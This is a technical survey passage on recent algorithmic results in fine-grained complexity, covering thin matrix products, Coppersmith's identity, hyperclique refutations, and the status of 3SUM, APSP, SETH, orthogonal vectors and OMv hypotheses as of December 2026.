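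The next step removes the weights. Saha and Ye divide the indices k into blocks and pick a random prime p slightly larger than the block size. For each block and each remainder u modulo p, they build a three-layer graph, with the indices i and j in the outer layers and a vertex (k,v) in the middle layer for every index k in the block and every remainder v. Vertex i is adjacent to (k,v) if a_ik leaves remainder v, and (k,v) is adjacent to j if b_kj leaves remainder u − v. So i and j have a common neighbour exactly when some k in the block makes a_ik + b_kj congruent to u modulo p. A block with no true solution passes this test with probability at most 1/2, so testing with about log n different primes eliminates nearly all false matches. They then search the remaining blocks directly.

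The middle layer has D ≈ p² vertices. For each remainder u, the algorithm needs answers only for the pairs (i,j) where c_ij has remainder u, which is about n²/p = n²/√D pairs on average. There are about n/p blocks and p remainders, so the algorithm solves about n such graph problems. If each took n² steps, the total would be n³ and the reduction would gain nothing. Any algorithm that solves each problem faster than n² by a factor of a fixed power of n makes APSP truly subcubic.

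### Computing only the wanted entries

In matrix terms, the task is to multiply an n by D matrix by a D by n matrix, where D is a small power of n, and output only n²/√D specified entries of the product. Computing each entry as a separate inner product takes n²·√D operations. Alman and Vassilevska Williams's pruned version of Coppersmith's algorithm, mentioned in the section on triangles, takes O(n²/D^0.063) when n ≥ D^18.

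Coppersmith's algorithm starts from an identity that Schönhage published in 1981. Take numbers a₁, a₂, a₃ and b₁, b₂, b₃, a 3 by 3 table u whose columns each sum to zero, and a 3 by 3 table v whose rows each sum to zero. Then

Σ (a_i + ε·u_ij)(b_j + ε·v_ij) − (a₁+a₂+a₃)(b₁+b₂+b₃) = ε²·Σ u_ij·v_ij,

where the sums run over all nine pairs (i,j). The mixed terms vanish because each a_i multiplies a row sum of v and each b_j multiplies a column sum of u. As ε goes to zero, the nine products on the left tend to the nine numbers a_i·b_j. If the last column of u and the last row of v are zero, each table has four free entries, and the right side contains the inner product of two arbitrary vectors of length 4. Ten multiplications therefore do the work of 9 + 4 = 13.

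The algorithm applies the identity recursively to blocks, L levels deep. At each level, an output comes either from the nine products (an outer level) or from the inner product (an inner level). An output with m inner levels is a sum of D = 4^m terms. Computing it requires one particular product at each outer level and all ten products at each inner level.

For example, let L = 40 and m = 2, so D = 16. There are 780 ways to choose the two inner levels and 9^38 ways to choose the products at the other 38, which gives 780·9^38 outputs. The table sorts the multiplications by how often they use the tenth product, (a₁+a₂+a₃)(b₁+b₂+b₃). Multiplications that use it more than twice don't contribute to any of these outputs.

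| Uses of the tenth product | Multiplications, in units of 9^38 | How many each output needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 780 | 1 |
| 1 | 360 | 18 |
| 0 | 81 | 81 |

If only a quarter of the outputs are wanted, which is the fraction 1/√D, the program needs 195 units of multiplications from the first row and at most 441 from the other two. The total is at most 636 units, fewer than the 780 units of outputs. Multiplications that use the tenth product often are easy to skip because few outputs need them, and the rest are too few to matter.

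The program must also limit the number of additions. The sums that prepare a multiplication depend on only one of the two matrices, so the program can compute them once per block and reuse them for every block of the other matrix. This sharing is one reason n must be so much larger than D, which makes the algorithm impractical. For D = 100, n must be at least 10^36, and D^0.063 is only about 1.34.

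### Why this is compatible with ω = 9/4

OpenAI's lower bound applies to circuits that output the whole product. For thin matrices, computing the whole product has exponent exactly 2 because the output has n² entries. An algorithm that outputs fewer entries can use fewer than n² operations. Covering all n² positions would take √D separate sets of wanted entries, for a total of n²·D^0.437 operations, which is above n² and so consistent with the lower bound.

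Kerr proved in 1970 that programs that use only minimum and addition need n³ operations for the (min,+)-product. This bound does not apply to the new algorithms either, because they take remainders and count triangles with ordinary arithmetic.

OpenAI's upper bound on ω did not lead to the new algorithms. Alman and Vassilevska Williams still quote ω < 2.372, and their key identities are more than forty years old. A better value of ω would not have helped, since even the old algorithms computed a thin product in n^(2+o(1)) operations, and the saving has to come from skipping outputs. Saha and Ye cite ω ≤ 9/4 but note that weaker bounds are enough. The lower bound of 9/4 came seven weeks later and only rules out algorithms.

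### Better exponents since October

If D = n^ε and computing the wanted entries takes n²/D^γ operations, the reductions can lower the exponents 2 and 3 by at most ε·γ. For Alman and Vassilevska Williams, this limit is 0.063/18 = 0.0035. Their reductions lower the exponent by a quarter of that for 3SUM, half for Exact Triangle and a sixth for APSP.

*Thin matrix products up to D ≤ N^0.172 and lossless reductions* (Majdoddin, 2026) improves both parts. It raises ε·γ to 0.077/14 = 0.0055 by using a different identity of Schönhage's, which computes a 2 by 2 outer product and an inner product of length 2 with five multiplications. Its new reductions keep the whole saving by choosing the moduli one prime at a time, with each prime chosen to minimize the remaining false matches.

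| | 3SUM | Exact Triangle | APSP, integer weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alman and Vassilevska Williams | 1.9992 | 2.9983 | 2.9995 |
| Saha and Ye | – | – | 2.9964 |
| Majdoddin | 1.9945 | 2.9945 | 2.9945 |

None of these exponents uses the new rectangular bounds. The deterministic algorithm for real weights in the section on distances has a lower exponent, 2.99297, and also covers integer weights, but the new bounds contribute almost nothing to it.

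Karingula and Lovett's follow-up paper, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), shows how to compute n²/D wanted entries in about n²/D^(1/4) time and gives weaker exponents for 3SUM and APSP.

### 3SUM without matrix multiplication

*3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) solves 3SUM in truly subquadratic time without matrix products. This is the clearest evidence that the refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis does not depend on ω.

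The method treats each number as the set of positions where its binary digits are 1. If two numbers have no 1 in the same position, adding them merges their sets, as in 101 + 010 = 111. Randomly scrambling the numbers modulo a prime gives each solution a chance of having this property, and repeating the scrambling enough times produces it. The task is then to determine, for each set C, whether it splits into a set A from one list and a set B from another, where A and B each have t elements and C has 2t.

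For every set S, let f(S) be the number of sets in the first list that are contained in S, and define g(S) in the same way for the second list. Then f(S)·g(S) is the number of pairs, with one set from each list, in which both sets are contained in S. The number of pairs whose union is C is the sum of f(S)·g(S) over all subsets S of C, with a plus sign if C has an even number of elements outside S and a minus sign otherwise. For example, if both lists consist of {1} and {2} and C is {1,2}, the sum is 2·2 − 1·1 − 1·1 + 0 = 2, and the two pairs are ({1},{2}) and ({2},{1}).

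The saving again comes from sharing work between sets C. Small sets S lie inside many sets C, so the program processes them once in advance. For each C, it then handles only the few larger subsets.

The approach also extends to k-SUM, the problem of finding k numbers that sum to zero. The k-SUM hypothesis is that this takes n^(⌈k/2⌉−o(1)) time, and Chan and colleagues refute it for every odd k. For k = 5, their algorithm takes n^(3−ε) time for some ε > 0. The hypothesis is still open for even k.

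### Hypercliques

In a 3-uniform hypergraph, each edge consists of three vertices. A hyperclique of size 4 is a set of four vertices whose four triples are all edges. The hyperclique hypothesis was that, for all k > h ≥ 3, finding k vertices whose h-element subsets are all edges takes n^(k−o(1)) time. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, refuted it in November for every such k and h. *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* gives another refutation. AI models found the main ideas for both papers.

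The main evidence for the hypothesis had been a theorem about tensor rank. Counting hypercliques of size 4 means evaluating

Σ A_xyz · B_xyw · C_xzw · D_yzw

over all x, y, z and w. The tensor of this sum has rank n⁴, so no Strassen-like identity can beat exhaustive search. But rank determines the cost only for tensors with three sides. With four, an algorithm can multiply intermediate results that each combine two inputs. For example, (Σ a_i·b_i)(Σ c_j·d_j) takes 2n + 1 multiplications, although its rank is n².

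Fischer's algorithm splits off the last digit i of y and the last digit j of z, and uses the identity

Σ U_ij·V_ij = Σ U_ij·V_ji + Σ (U_ij − U_ji)(V_ij − V_ji),

where the last sum runs over pairs with i < j. Here U_ij stands for the product of A and B, and V_ij for the product of C and D. Of the four inputs, A and D depend on both digits, B only on i, and C only on j. After the swap from V_ij to V_ji, both B and C depend on i alone, so only A and D contain j, and a matrix product can sum over it. With q possible digits, this leaves q main terms and q(q−1)/2 corrections instead of q² terms. For binary digits, there are three subproblems instead of four.

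In return, the entries of the four tables become matrices that grow at every step. The algorithm adapts the order of evaluation to each subproblem, finishes with fast matrix multiplication, and takes O(n^3.99999) time in total. The 6-clique algorithm in the section on triangles uses the same swap.

Two other hypotheses were refuted along with this one. One was that satisfying as many clauses as possible in a formula with clauses of k ≥ 3 variables (Max-k-SAT) takes about 2^n time. The other was that finding k ≥ 4 equally spaced numbers in a subset of {0, …, N} takes about N² time. October's satisfiability algorithms had not settled Max-k-SAT, because a formula can have on the order of n^k clauses and the known reductions to 3-SAT add at least one variable per clause. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) points out that those algorithms were already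 enough for formulas with O(n) clauses.

Fischer lists published lower bounds that are no longer supported, including those for detecting cycles in sparse graphs, finding lowest common ancestors and computing the diameter of geometric graphs. Some lower bounds in database theory survive because they assume only that no algorithm finds hypercliques in time nearly linear in the number of hyperedges.

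### Satisfiability and orthogonal vectors

The algorithms that refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) and its strong version (SETH) in October take 2^O(n·log log n/√(log n)) time for formulas with n variables and any fixed clause width. This bound is purely asymptotic, and *Lowered crossover points* calculates that the recursion behind Anthropic's algorithm gives no speedup for general 3-SAT formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

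Many lower bounds based on ETH survive in a slightly weaker form. Brunner and colleagues derive them from the Satisfiability Hypothesis, under which 3-SAT takes more than 2^(n^(1−ε)) time for every ε > 0. If a reduction turns a formula of size s into an instance of size about s^b, this hypothesis rules out algorithms that take 2^(n^(1/b−ε)) time. For Hamiltonian cycles in planar graphs, b is 2, so it rules out 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) time, whereas ETH excluded 2^(o(√n)) time.

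SETH had also supported the orthogonal vectors hypothesis. The orthogonal vectors problem is to decide, given two lists of n vectors of zeros and ones, whether some vector from the first list and some vector from the second have no 1 in the same position. Trying all pairs takes about n² steps. The hypothesis is that for every ε > 0 there is a constant c such that no algorithm solves the problem in n^(2−ε) time for all vectors of length c·log n.

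Ryan Williams reduced satisfiability to orthogonal vectors. His reduction splits the variables of a formula into two halves and makes a vector for each assignment of each half, with a 1 for every clause that the assignment leaves unsatisfied. Two vectors from different halves are orthogonal exactly when their assignments together satisfy every clause. A formula with n variables gives 2^(n/2) vectors in each list, so a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would solve satisfiability in time c^n for some constant c < 2. A fast algorithm for satisfiability would not give one for orthogonal vectors, because the reduction goes in only one direction.

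There is therefore one less argument for the hypothesis, but it remains open. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also explain why their methods may not work for orthogonal vectors. Researchers already knew how to solve 3SUM with only O(n·log² n) comparisons if all other work is free, but they know no such shortcut for orthogonal vectors. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* proves unconditionally that circuits of any fixed depth need at least n^(2−ε) gates when the length of the vectors is a sufficiently large power of log n. This is only moderate support for the hypothesis, because programs are not limited to constant depth.

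### Online matrix–vector products

In the online matrix–vector problem (OMv), a program may first preprocess an n by n Boolean matrix M. It then receives n vectors one at a time and must output each product Mv before seeing the next vector. If all the vectors arrived together, one matrix product would compute every Mv in n^(9/4+o(1)) time. The OMv conjecture is that the online version takes n^(3−o(1)) time in total, and many lower bounds for problems on changing graphs depend on it.

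Nobody has refuted this conjecture, and Abboud and colleagues still derive new results from it. One concerns matrices in which no three columns show all eight patterns of zeros and ones among the rows. A known algorithm solves OMv for such matrices in about n^2.5 time, and the conjecture implies that this is optimal up to a factor of n^o(1).

The hinted versions, on which van den Brand and colleagues based their lower bounds for changing matrices, are less secure. In one, M is n by t, and the program first receives a t by n matrix V as a hint. It then receives the index of the column v of V that it has to multiply by M. It can compute all of MV as soon as the hint arrives, or wait for the index and compute only Mv, in nt steps. The conjecture was that no program is polynomially faster than both options.

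Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted the conjecture for thin hints. For t = n^0.05, their algorithm takes n^1.997 steps after receiving the hint and n^1.022 after the column is chosen, while the conjecture required either about n² steps in the first phase or about n^1.05 in the second. They refuted two related conjectures in the same way. All three refutations hold for t up to about n^0.12, and Majdoddin extends the range to n^0.172.

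The main lower bounds for updating an inverse use hints of about n^0.53, or √n with the new rectangular exponents, so these refutations do not affect them. However, Abboud and colleagues report that Alman, Nogler and Vassilevska Williams have since found faster algorithms for dynamic matrix inversion. If the new algorithms also cover the cases where the conditional bounds were tight, the hinted conjectures fail there too, and the update time of n^1.30992 is no longer the best.

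### The hypotheses in one table

The table lists each hypothesis with its conjectured minimum running time, up to factors of n^o(1) or 2^o(n), and its status in early December 2026.

| Hypothesis | Asserted minimum time | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | n² | False since 5 October |
| APSP and Exact Triangle | n³ | False since 5 October |
| Zero-weight k-clique | n^k | False since 5 October |
| Hinted matrix–vector products | depends on the hint | False for thin hints since 5 October |
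| ETH, for 3-SAT | 2^(δn) for some δ > 0 | False since 26 October |
| SETH, for wide clauses | approaches 2^n | False since October |
| k-SUM, odd k ≥ 5 | n^((k+1)/2) | False by 17 November |
| Hyperclique | n^k | False since November |
| Max-k-SAT, k ≥ 3 | 2^n | False since November |
| k-SUM, even k ≥ 4 | n^(k/2) | Open |
| Satisfiability with clauses of unlimited width | 2^n | Open |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis | 2^(n^(1−ε)) for every ε > 0 | Open |
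| Orthogonal vectors | n² | Open |
| OMv | n³ | Open |
| Triangle detection | n^(9/4) | Open |
| Boolean products, combinatorial algorithms | n³ | Open |

The k-clique hypothesis is false for large k, as the section on triangles explains.

### Tracing a lower bound to its source

A dominating set is a set of vertices such that every other vertex has a neighbour in it. Mihai Pătraşcu and Ryan Williams proved in 2010 that for k ≥ 3, finding a dominating set of k vertices in n^(k−ε) time would refute SETH. Since SETH is false, the theorem as stated no longer gives a lower bound.

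The next step is to look for a hypothesis between SETH and the result. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* credits Fischer, Künnemann and Redzic with observing that such an algorithm would also refute the orthogonal vectors hypothesis for k lists. This hypothesis is that, given k lists of n vectors each, it takes n^(k−o(1)) time to choose one vector from each list so that no position has a 1 in all k chosen vectors.

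We can check this with a short reduction. The graph has a vertex for each vector and one for each position, and each vector is joined to every position where it has a 0. All vectors in the same list are joined to one another, and each list has two extra vertices that are adjacent only to its vectors. A dominating set of size k must contain exactly one vector from each list, because no other k vertices cover both extra vertices of every list. The chosen vectors must also cover every position, so at each position at least one of them has a 0. The graph has about kn vertices, so a dominating set algorithm that takes n^(k−ε) time would solve the orthogonal vectors problem equally fast, and the lower bound therefore survives under a different hypothesis.

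Lower bounds for attention, an operation that language models use to combine information from different parts of a text, survive for the same reason. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026) notes that these bounds were stated under SETH, but that their proofs rely on the hardness of orthogonal vectors.

The last step is to recompute the upper bound, which comes from the standard algorithm for finding a dominating set of size k. The algorithm lists all sets of ⌈k/2⌉ vertices and all sets of ⌊k/2⌋ vertices, and records which vertices each set leaves uncovered. A Boolean product of shape (⌈k/2⌉, 1, ⌊k/2⌋) then finds the pairs of sets that together cover every vertex. With the older rectangular bounds, this took n^(k+o(1)) time only for k ≥ 7. The new formula gives exponent k whenever 1 ≤ ⌈k/2⌉·⌊k/2⌋/k, which holds for every k ≥ 4, so the upper bound now matches the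 conditional lower bound for these k. For k = 3, the algorithm has exponent ω(2,1,1) = 3.125, and the lower bound is n^(3−o(1)).
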